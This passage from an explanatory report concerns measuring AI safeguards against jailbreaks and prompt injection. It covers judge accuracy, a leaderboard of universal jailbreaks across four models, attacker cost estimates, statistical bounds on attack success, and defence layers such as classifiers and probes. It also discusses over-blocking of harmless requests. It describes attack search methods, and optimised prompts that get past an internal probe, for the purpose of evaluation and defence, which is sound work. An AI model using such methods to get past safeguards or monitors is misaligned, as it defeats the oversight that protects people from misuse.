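The size of these errors varies widely between judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with the majority verdicts of people on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the job recognised 97.4% of the real successes, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged as successes were failed attacks. Three general chat models, instructed to act as judges, flagged fewer failures by mistake in most cases, but recognised only 6% to 65% of the successes. On the same replies, the classifier would therefore report about 117 successes for every 100 real ones, and the worst chat model would report about seven.

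Judges are also sensitive to presentation and to their own instructions. When Gao surrounded harmful replies with harmless-sounding text and left the harmful part unchanged, the chat models reversed their verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tests judges on Chinese questions and answers, cites other work in which researchers changed only the judging model's prompt and measured a different rate of harmful responses.

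A judge distorts comparisons most when its errors depend on the system or the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues collected several examples. One research team found that two judges often mistook an older Claude model's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Some attacks confuse the target so badly that it produces nonsense related to the request, which common judges count as success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges become less reliable when the replies come from jailbreak attacks or unfamiliar models, which are the replies that red teams most need to judge. A new attack may therefore score higher than an old one only because the judge wrongly counts more of the replies as harmful.

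Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target system and, where it matters, for each attack method. This requires a lot of human labelling, and few published studies do it.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI published a large test with unusually full details of its judges, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared four models, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeeded on at least 75% of the goals in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

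The 360 attack goals cover five domains, with 72 in each. Half have an openly harmful purpose. The other half are requests for technical information that has little legitimate use, however politely the request is worded. Two specialists reviewed each of these technical requests. They disagreed somewhat about the chemical and explosives goals, where dangerous knowledge overlaps more with what is used in industry and teaching.

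Goals that break no rule can inflate a success rate, so Timm and colleagues ran two checks. They asked the four models to classify every goal as harmful or harmless, and counted a blocked or refused question as "harmful". All but one of the 1,440 results were "harmful". They also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. Repetition alone therefore explains very little of the success against these models, though it explained much of the success against Llama 2.

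The team assembled 67 attack building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can combine into more than 100 million variants. It tested 1,500 of these variants. A program chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. All were static attacks, meaning nobody revised them in response to a model's replies.

Trying every variant on every goal and every model would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the team screened the variants in three stages. At each stage, the team chose which variants advanced separately for each combination of model and domain.

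| Stage | Goals in the domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | At least 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 new goals | At least 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | At least 54 (75%) |

The first stage alone took 240,000 attempts. A variant that always fails gets only eight attempts per domain, and only promising variants go on to the longer final test. The 72 goals in the last stage include the 32 that the variant was already tested on, so a variant that was lucky early on keeps some advantage.

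Three automated judges, all using the small model GPT-5.4 mini, scored each reply from 0 to 1. The first scored how fully the reply complied with the request, and the second scored how relevant it was to the goal. The third compared the reply with a checklist of harmful content for that goal. An attack counted as successful only if the first two scores reached 0.75 and the third reached 0.5. Requiring all three makes false positives rarer but makes it more likely that successful attacks are missed.

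### How people checked the three judges

Five members of FAR.AI's red team read 600 replies and labelled each one as a success or a failure. They had written instructions to judge the substance of the whole reply. One that opens with an apology still counts if it goes on to give usable instructions, and a cheerful opening counts for nothing if the rest is harmless. A second person labelled a fifth of the replies independently, and the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. (Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce.)

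In the first comparison, the automated judges marked 10 of 340 failed attacks as successes and missed 74 of 260 successful ones. The team then relabelled the 84 replies on which people and the automated judges had disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts, and agreed with the automated judges on 18. This brought final agreement to 89.0%, with a false-positive rate of 2.3% (8 of 354) and a false-negative rate of 23.6% (58 of 246).

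The second look shows how much human labels can vary, since it reversed all five successes that people had first found among the GPT-5.5 replies. But it could only improve the programs' record, because the team did not recheck the 516 replies on which people and programs had agreed. Some of those verdicts may also have been wrong.

With these error rates, the correction makes a large difference. If a variant has a measured success rate of 58%, the estimated true rate is

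(0.58 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) = 0.75.

Because the judges miss some successes, an attack that really works on three quarters of the goals would score only 58% on average, well short of FAR.AI's 75% threshold. To score 75%, it would have to work on about 98% of the goals. The published numbers of universal jailbreaks are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some.

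This correction is only an illustration, because the error rates vary by domain. The judges missed a third of the real successes in biology and 11.4% in cyber, and produced no false positives in either. The same measured rate of 58% would therefore correspond to a true rate of 87% in biology and 65% in cyber. In chemistry, the false-positive rate was 7.6%, much higher than elsewhere.

For the two more vulnerable models in the check, the team chose the replies so that the automated judges had flagged about half of them. If the judges rejected most replies in the full test, the 600 checked replies under-represented rejected replies and the successes among them. The share of successes that the judges missed could then be well above 23.6%. The check also included only one of the four models in the final comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other replies came from Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus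 4.7, and error rates for one model may not hold for its successor.

The labels also do not establish whether the replies would have helped anyone. The labellers were experts in red teaming but not in chemistry or biology. For technical goals, they asked whether a reply was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to assess, but no specialist assessed the replies. Earlier research found that jailbroken models give worse answers, an effect called the jailbreak tax. Timm and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that the effect disappears as models become more capable, and they plan to test capability in later editions.

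The study also did not compare the replies with what weaker tools provide. It built the judges' checklists from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, so a reply that met the checklist contained the kind of material that a freely available model had already supplied. The study is good evidence about whether safeguards hold, but much weaker evidence about how much danger each failure adds.

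### What the leaderboard found

The four models fell into two groups, with nothing in between.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

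The red-teamer's experience made universal variants much more common. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert variants were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert variants were also more likely to work in several domains at once. But expert and random variants mostly exploited the same weaknesses. Their average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, so random search was already a good guide to where each model was weak.

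Judge error could not plausibly explain a gap between 385 and zero, because the judges would have had to miss nearly every success on two models while recognising most of them on the others. The human check offers some evidence against this. People reviewed 200 randomly chosen replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, earlier models from the same two companies, and found no real successes after the second look. The team also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with the full set of variants and found no universal jailbreaks in either.

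The biology results are harder to interpret. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. But if the judges missed a third of successes, even an attack that always worked would average only 67% and fail the final stage. They can't have missed that many for every variant, because ten expert variants passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Most of the zeros are more likely due to the companies guarding biology more closely. With no jailbreak applied, their systems blocked more than 80% of the biology requests before the model began to answer.

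Newer models were not always safer. The ten biology jailbreaks no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but the team found at least as many jailbreaks in each of the other four domains as on Grok 4.3. FAR.AI has used the results to propose a minimum standard for safeguards.

### What does it cost to find a jailbreak?

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 by dividing what they spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, so the total must have been about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 (63 times $58) and about $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This average is easy to understand, but it doesn't describe a real attacker well because an attacker needs only one jailbreak. It also counts ten minor versions of one idea as ten separate jailbreaks.

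Their appendix contains a second estimate, based on an imaginary attacker with limited resources. The attacker picks variants in random order and tries each on eight requests from a domain. If fewer than half succeed, the attacker moves on to the next variant. Otherwise, the attacker continues to 103 requests, and if at least 75% succeed, accepts the variant and stops. The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation for telling a true success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% chance of accepting the weaker variant and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one. But those odds would need a cut-off of about 82%. With the cut-off at 75%, a variant whose true rate is exactly 75% passes about half the time.

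The expected cost is then a product of four quantities:

price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × redundancy factor.

In an example with invented numbers, if 10% of variants survive the first eight requests, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 requests per variant. If 20 variants in a pool of 1,000 would pass both tests, the attacker tries about 50 variants to find one. At five cents per request, the search costs about $44. The redundancy factor is 1 when the successful variants have nothing in common, and it rises as they share more building blocks. A factor of 2 doubles the estimate to $88, because 20 versions of the same trick are harder to find than 20 different tricks.

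By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206, depending on the domain, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro between $307 and $581, excluding biology. An attacker who skips the quick screen and gives every variant the full test pays $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5 and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team also varied the other assumptions, and Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

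The ranking of domains is less stable. FAR.AI's public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. In the second estimate, cyber is the most expensive, at $206, of the four domains where random search broke the model. The summary also reports that $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical report supports only a weaker claim, because it counts any variant that is universal in at least one domain, and random search found none in biology.

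The search found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the team could not calculate a cost per discovery, and the $14,000 is only a lower bound. If a pool of this size contained three universal jailbreaks on average, a search would find none only about 5% of the time. The team therefore calculated the cost as if there were three, and got $14,200. They are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, finding one this way would cost at least that much. The bound grows with the number of failed variants, so a longer search that also found none would have raised it without any change to the models. Grok 4.5 has the same bound in biology as Claude Fable 5, but this is not evidence that their biology safeguards are equally strong.

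FAR.AI puts the spread between the models at more than a hundredfold, but that compares average actual spending ($58) with a lower bound from the second method ($14,000). The second method, applied to both models and using the median of the five domains, gives $164 for Grok 4.5 and a gap that is still at least 87-fold.

All the dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and collection of building blocks. Someone starting from nothing would have to pay for those too, while an expert might need far fewer attempts. The test also left out agents and adaptive attacks, which change in response to a model's replies. Timm and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as more expensive to run but particularly effective against the best-defended models. The $14,000 bound covers only the tested pool of attacks, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who uses adaptive methods.

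## How many failed attacks justify a pass?

Suppose the dealership's testers try 200 goals once each and never get a price. The measured attack success rate is 0%, but the chatbot may still be breakable, because an attack that works once in a thousand tries will usually fail 200 times in a row. The testers can only rule out success rates high enough to make 200 straight failures very unlikely.

### The rule of three

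Let p be the true chance that an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually call a result too surprising when its probability is below 5%. The largest p that the testers can't rule out by this standard is the 95% upper bound, which satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

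p ≈ 3/n.

For the dealership, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%. Its pass mark is 1%, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that the chatbot meets it. The exact equation gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, so the testers need 299 independent failed attacks to support a success rate below 1%. A pass mark of 0.1% would need 2,995.

The 95% means that a chatbot with a true rate of 1% or more would survive 299 attempts at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a chatbot that survives them has a 95% chance of having a true rate under 1%. If nearly all the chatbots tested have rates of 1% or more, many of those that pass will be bad ones that passed by chance.

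When judges miss some successful attacks, testers need more recorded failures to justify a pass. In the human check of FAR.AI's leaderboard, the automated judges missed 23.6% of the real successes. At that miss rate, a true success rate of 1% would be measured as about 0.76%, and testers would need 391 recorded failures to rule out a true rate of 1%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, attacks on Claude Opus 5 working as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample with one result each, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%. This is a good result, but the test is far too small to show that anyone has solved the problem.

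### Results close to the pass mark

Once some attacks succeed, the true rate can lie on either side of the measured one, so testers need an interval. The Wilson interval contains every true rate p for which the measured rate r is within 1.96 standard errors of p, where one standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p gives

[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

A jailbreak that succeeds on 54 of 72 goals just meets FAR.AI's threshold, but its interval runs from about 64% to 84%, so it might work on fewer than two thirds of similar goals. One that succeeds on 53 just misses the threshold and might work on more than 80%.

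The dealership's hypothetical result of six successes in 200 goals has an interval of 1.4% to 6.4%. The true attack success rate is clearly above 1%, but the test can't show that it is below 5%.

A developer therefore has to decide whether the pass mark applies to the measured rate or to the upper bound. If the dealership accepts a measured rate of up to 1%, it allows attacks to succeed on two of 200 goals, and a chatbot with a true rate of 2% passes about 24% of the time. Applying the mark to the upper bound is much stricter, because the chatbot then has to allow no successful attacks in 299 attempts, at most one in 473, or at most two in 628.

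The strict rule also fails many good systems. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 attempts without a successful attack. It has a 39% chance of passing the 628-attempt version, so a bigger test is fairer and more informative. But a blue team whose sound chatbot fails will want to test it again.

### Testing until the system passes

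A rule that requires 150 attempts with no successes supports the claim that the attack success rate is below about 2%. A system with a true rate of 2% passes with probability 0.98^150, or about 5%. If the developer runs the test ten times and keeps the best result, the probability of at least one pass rises to about 39%. This is the same best-of-K formula, applied to the developer's repeated tests instead of an attacker's repeated attempts.

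A team can pass by chance without cheating if it fails the test, adjusts a setting and tests again. If the adjustment did nothing, the second test just gives the same system another chance to pass. The same thing happens when a developer tests ten snapshots of a model during training and releases the one that passed.

The simplest remedy is to combine the results of every test. Ten rounds on the 2% system would produce about 30 successful attacks in 1,500 attempts, which clearly points to a rate near 2%. A developer can also set a maximum number of tests in advance and make each one harder to pass. With up to ten tests, dividing the 5% risk of a false pass equally leaves 0.5% per test, so each test requires 263 attempts without a successful attack instead of 150. With up to three tests, each requires 203.

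After a repair, the old results no longer describe the system, so a retest is legitimate. The retest needs fresh goals, because the blue team has seen the old ones and may have fixed only those. Testers should still try the old goals to check the repair, but only the fresh ones can support a new bound on the attack success rate.

Testers sometimes have to throw out a result because of a mistake. Anthropic discloses in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) that Gray Swan had labelled some earlier runs "without thinking" when a changed default had left extended thinking on. A retest rule can allow for such errors, as long as it voids the result whether the system passed or failed.

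### When 8,000 attempts are worth 40

The bound of 3/n assumes that every attempt is a new, independent draw, but repeated attempts at the same goal are rarely independent. The Fable 5.1 card gives clear evidence of this from a test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 prompt injection attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without the safeguards specific to prompt injection, 9.26% of the 8,000 attempts succeeded. If each attempt had independently had a 9.26% chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios. It broke 31, and all 200 attempts failed in each of the other nine.

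Anthropic also ran the test with its "probes", which inspect incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. The attacker's success rate fell to 2.05% of attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 scenarios at that rate, but it did so in 18.

A standard correction for this clustering divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ measures how similar the results within a scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 200 attempts per scenario and a ρ of only 0.1, the 8,000 attempts are equivalent to about 383 independent ones. With a ρ of 1, they are equivalent to 40.

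If an attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios and all 8,000 failed, the upper bound on the average success rate would be about 0.04% for further attempts of the same kind on those scenarios. For new scenarios, the sample size is only 40, so the upper bound on the share that this attacker could break within 200 attempts would be 7.2%. A developer who quotes the 0.04% figure when customers face new situations is greatly overstating the evidence.

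Testers who want to know about unseen goals should therefore usually add goals before adding attempts. In a simulation with 159 goals, Feng and colleagues could estimate the spread of success chances almost as well with 50 attempts per goal as with 1,000.

With only 40 scenarios, chance can also make a defense look harmful. On Claude Sonnet 5 without extended thinking, the attacker broke four scenarios with the probes off and seven with them on. The probes are unlikely to have helped the attacker, and the Wilson intervals overlap widely (4% to 23% and 9% to 32%), so the difference is probably noise.

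### Success rates after 1, 10 and 15 attempts

The same system card reports how attack success grows with repeated attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the US and UK government testing institutes, describe the public competition behind the benchmark in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* For the benchmark, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models, covering 37 scenarios.

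| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. On an earlier benchmark from the same firm, the rate for the older Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 33.6% after ten attempts. The two benchmarks used different attacks, so the drop since then is only a rough sign of progress.

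The figures for Fable 5.1 are based on only five successful attacks. In 1,653 runs, a classifier handed the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and one attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 handled the other 5,471 runs itself, and four attacks succeeded. Anthropic concludes that the handovers do not weaken the defence, but these runs can't settle that, because the 95% interval for one success in 1,653 extends to about 0.34%, nearly five times the 0.07% rate when Fable 5.1 handled the task itself. Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded more often, in 1.13% of runs with a handover and 1.43% without, so those results support the conclusion better.

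The measured attack success rate can also change while the model stays the same. The Decoder reported that Opus 5's system card listed a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. By the time of the Fable 5.1 card, the figure was 4.8%. In between, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results and had started to count runs with handovers. Any bound supported by the first test applied only to the first set of attacks.

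### Why a skilled attacker is not a random sample

Two tests of the same model on the same kind of task can give very different results. On the benchmark, ready-made attacks on Fable 5.1 in coding scenarios succeeded 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts. In the other coding test, the automated attacker, which had trained on that test's 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, succeeded on 9.26% of single attempts. The scenarios in the two tests differ, which may explain part of the gap, but the ranking of the models also changes. The benchmark attacks succeeded more often against Opus 5 than against Fable 5.1, while the trained attacker succeeded less often against Opus 5, at 2.68%.

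Anthropic calls the conditions of the coding test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually know less about the system they are attacking and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. This is fair for typical attackers, but a release decision may depend on unusual ones.

Random sampling is a poor model of someone who searches for a weakness. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 gets a price from the dealership's chatbot every time. If testers pick 299 prompts at random, they will miss it about 97% of the time and correctly report that the average success rate is below 1%. But a customer who knows the prompt will get a price on the first try.

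Attackers also vary a lot in how often they succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, lists 4,508 red-teamers who made 5.7 million attempts, with a success rate of 2.8%. Only 1,179 of them ever succeeded. Some of the others may have made just a few attempts, but the average across all participants was more than 1,200. An average participant's results are therefore a bad guide to what the best can do.

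A test with 299 failures and no successes bounds the attack success rate only for the attack method, system version, safeguards and judge used in that test. If testers drew goals and attacks independently by that method, and the judge counted at least 1% of attempts as successes on average, all 299 attempts would fail at most 5% of the time. Someone with a better method could succeed more often than the bound suggests.

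### Forecasting failures that the test is too small to find

A released model receives far more requests than testers can send, so a test can miss rare failures even if its attacks are typical. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to try to predict the worst failures among tens of thousands. They estimated each query's chance of producing a failure, however small, rather than waiting for one to occur. A developer can do this with little computation by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

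The researchers then looked at how the highest chances grow with the number of queries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has a 10^−6 chance of producing the harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The researchers assumed that it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst query in 100,000 would then produce the harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, even if the testers had never seen that answer. In the experiments, they fitted this trend to the ten highest chances in each test.

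In one study, researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then forecast the highest chance that any single query, among 10,000 to 90,000 of them, would draw a harmful answer. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates matter most because they make a developer overconfident. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

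A tenfold error is still large when a release depends on the forecast, since a forecast of 0.5% could mean 5%. The test queries and the later ones also came from the same generator, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports good forecasts from a similar approach. It used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst risks in the other 70%. The set consisted of 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each, so the forecasts were again for queries similar to those already tested.

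A stronger attack can change how success grows with the number of samples. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that success grows slowly without an injected attack, roughly as a power law, but can grow exponentially with one. A developer who fits a curve to weak attacks will therefore underestimate a strong one, and the error will be largest after many attempts.

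### Queries and computation

A developer worried about one determined attacker may care more about how much work the first success takes than about the success rate. Security engineers call this the work factor and have long used it to rate ciphers. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying it to language models. In its example, two models receive the same harmful request. One complies on the first attempt and the other only on the tenth. The attack success rate within ten attempts is 100% for both, although the second model takes ten times as much effort to break.

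If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the success rate and the average effort give the same information. *TRACE* (2026) uses a more general formula, which divides the average effort per goal by the attack success rate. If testers use an average of 20 queries on each goal and achieve 5% of the goals, they use 400 queries per success. With no successes, the formula would divide by zero, but the rule of three still gives a lower limit. By that rule, n independent failures support an average of at least n/3 attempts per success.

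*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) handles unachieved goals with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The testers know only that such a goal would have taken more effort than they spent. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead scores each success lower the more queries it needed and gives failures zero. This is convenient for ranking attacks, but the average doesn't show whether successes were rare or slow.

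Some attacks use much more computation per query than others, so Ehghaghi and colleagues added up the operations of the target model, the judge and any model that helps the attacker. They ran three kinds of attack on small open models, with up to ten steps per goal. One applied fixed templates, one had a second language model rewrite failed prompts, and one used the target's weights to search for text that weakens its refusals. For each attack, they measured the computation needed to succeed on half of the goals.

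On the base version of the model Tulu 3, before any safety training, all three attacks succeeded on every goal within ten steps. Their success rates after ten steps were therefore the same, even though the search using the weights needed 6.4 times as much computation as the templates to succeed on half the goals.

The measure also showed that safety training had uneven effects. Templates succeeded on 86% of goals against the model Qwen3-4B and on 83% against a version with extra safety training. The attacker's average gain per unit of computation fell by about 28%, so the training helped more than the success rates suggest. However, the attack that used the weights had a higher success rate against the version with extra training (67%) than against the original (36%). Against the version with extra training, an attacker using templates also needed about five times as much computation to reach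 half of the harassment goals as to reach half of the cybercrime goals.

Computation has its own problems as a measure of safety. The search took twenty times as much computation on the largest of three Qwen2.5 models as on the smallest. But the largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, and each step takes more computation on a bigger model, so much of the increase comes from running the model rather than from resistance to attack. *Fair ASR* (2026) objects that outsiders generally can't find out how much computation a closed model uses, and that a single total mixes resources with different limits. It compares attacks by giving them the same number of calls to the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a defence, so a serious attacker may need less computation than their figures suggest.

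### Hours of expert work

The best-known effort figures come from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose red team records how long it needs to find a universal jailbreak. Davies compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak took about ten minutes for the first model, using a public attack the team already knew, and more than seven hours for the second. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort and says it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

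Attack times vary widely around the averages. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours for requests related to biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Across models from different companies, times ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. A single time for a model is therefore as ambiguous as a single success rate.

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and one timing per model is very little data. Suppose a team is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of searching. If a single search takes seven hours, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about two hours to more than 270. If two models are timed once each and one takes 42 times as long as the other, the interval for the true ratio runs from just over 1 to about 1,600. These ranges are only illustrative, because real experts learn as they search.

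A measurement in expert hours also goes out of date when someone automates the work. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool might need money for queries more than skill or time.

The effort an attack requires can also collapse when someone publishes a jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes this possibility in a simulation of the harm from a released model. An attacker's chance of success rises with the time spent, and working safeguards slow that rise. Once a universal jailbreak becomes public, every attacker's chance rises as fast as it would without safeguards. The simulation combines these chances with the number of attackers and the expected damage per success to estimate the risk per year. In such a model,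 safeguards that delay each attacker by seven hours may greatly reduce the risk before a jailbreak is published but not afterwards.

### What a decision-maker can do with each figure

A success rate is most useful when many people attempt an attack, each attempt takes little effort, and each success does limited harm. If 10,000 visitors a month try to get a price from the dealership and 0.1% succeed, the managers can expect about ten quoted prices a month and decide whether that is acceptable. Knowing that an expert needs seven hours to succeed would help them little.

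Relying on this calculation is riskier for prompt injection, because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attack averages one success. But if the result depends mostly on the email, most emails will fail in every inbox, and about one in a thousand will succeed in nearly all of them. The average is the same, but a rare attack that succeeds almost everywhere is much harder to insure against or clean up than scattered single successes.

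For a universal jailbreak in a dangerous field, the effort needed to find one is usually the better guide, since a single success can get the model to answer many harmful requests. A decision-maker can compare the hours or dollars required with what the attackers in the threat model have. Seven hours of professional work may deter a curious student, but a well-funded group could easily pay for it. The comparison only works if the testers were about as skilled as those attackers and started with similar tools.

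An effort test that finds nothing has the same statistical limit as a series of attacks that all fail. If a team searches for 100 hours without finding a jailbreak, and its chance of finding one is the same in every hour, the result supports the claim that this team would need at least 33 hours on average to find one, though a better team might need only an afternoon.

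## How are defences matched to measured attacks?

Once testers know which attacks succeed and how often, the blue team has to decide what to change. The dealership could retrain its chatbot, adjust the price classifier, limit how many questions a visitor can ask, or close the accounts of people who keep attacking it. These changes address different failures, and each can make the chatbot worse for honest customers.

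### Which layer addresses which failure

| Layer | Measured failure | Number that should fall | Side effects to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model complies with plain harmful requests | One-shot rate on unaltered requests | Refusals of harmless requests; worse answers elsewhere |
| Input and output classifiers | Jailbreaks get past the model's own refusals | Success rate of jailbreaks | Harmless requests blocked; computing cost; delay |
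| Monitors on internal signals | Disguised requests and replies look harmless as text | Success rate of disguised attacks | Harmless requests blocked |
| Access limits | Attackers and professionals send the same requests | Success rate for unvetted users | Professionals shut out; time spent on vetting |
| Account monitoring and bans | Attackers succeed after many attempts | Attempts per attacker, and so the best-of-K rate | Innocent users banned; staff time |

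Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline, is much less effective against jailbreaks than against plain requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sent thousands of jailbreak attempts to a Claude model protected only by its own training, and it refused 14% of them.

A blue team can retrain a classifier without changing the model it protects. An output classifier can also score a reply as the model writes it and stop the reply partway, so a jailbreak that gets past the input classifier may still fail.

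Monitors on internal signals use the numbers that a model computes while it processes text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, combines these numbers into a harm score. The model already computes these numbers, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

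Anthropic argues in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal signals than its output, but this isn't true of every probe that reads those signals. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a probe on an older open model. It blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the 100 prompts that an attack program had optimised.

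Sometimes no classifier can separate attackers from legitimate users. Anthropic gives the example of penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a client's systems with permission. This work differs from an attack in who does it and who authorised it, and a classifier can't determine either from the text of a request. Anthropic therefore blocks this work for the general public on Claude Fable 5, and is developing programmes that give vetted professionals a less restricted version of the model.

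A company can also limit how many times each user may attempt an attack. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a limit of ten attempts holds an attacker's overall chance to about 10%. Bans also limit attempts. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off the company's classifiers. This could work well alongside a strong classifier, because an attacker who needs thousands of attempts will be blocked many times. But the attacker can spread those attempts over many accounts.

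### Why one figure is not enough

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore stops 95 harmful requests, misses five, and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones (0.5% of 999,900). Only about one in 54 of the blocked requests is harmful, even though both percentages sound good.

If the company banned people at their first blocked request, nearly everyone it banned would be innocent. Repeated blocks are better evidence of misuse. A customer who sends 100 harmless requests, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a block, has less than a 2 in 10,000 chance of being blocked five times. In practice, over-blocking is concentrated on certain people, such as a biology student who asks about biology all day and might be blocked five times in an afternoon.

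The five misses are also less reassuring than they look, because attackers can try again.

For every change, a blue team therefore needs to measure the attack success rate on the same attacks and the over-blocking rate on the same harmless requests, both before and after the change, along with any added cost or delay. The company pays the added cost on every request, including the 999,900 harmless ones, and a classifier that waits for a complete reply delays every user.

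The over-blocking rate depends on which harmless requests the testers choose, just as the attack success rate depends on which attacks they choose. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several safeguards to block 1% of a collection of harmless general instructions, but the rate differed on other harmless collections. A blue team should measure over-blocking both on ordinary traffic and on the harmless requests closest to the forbidden subject, where over-blocking does the most damage.

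### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

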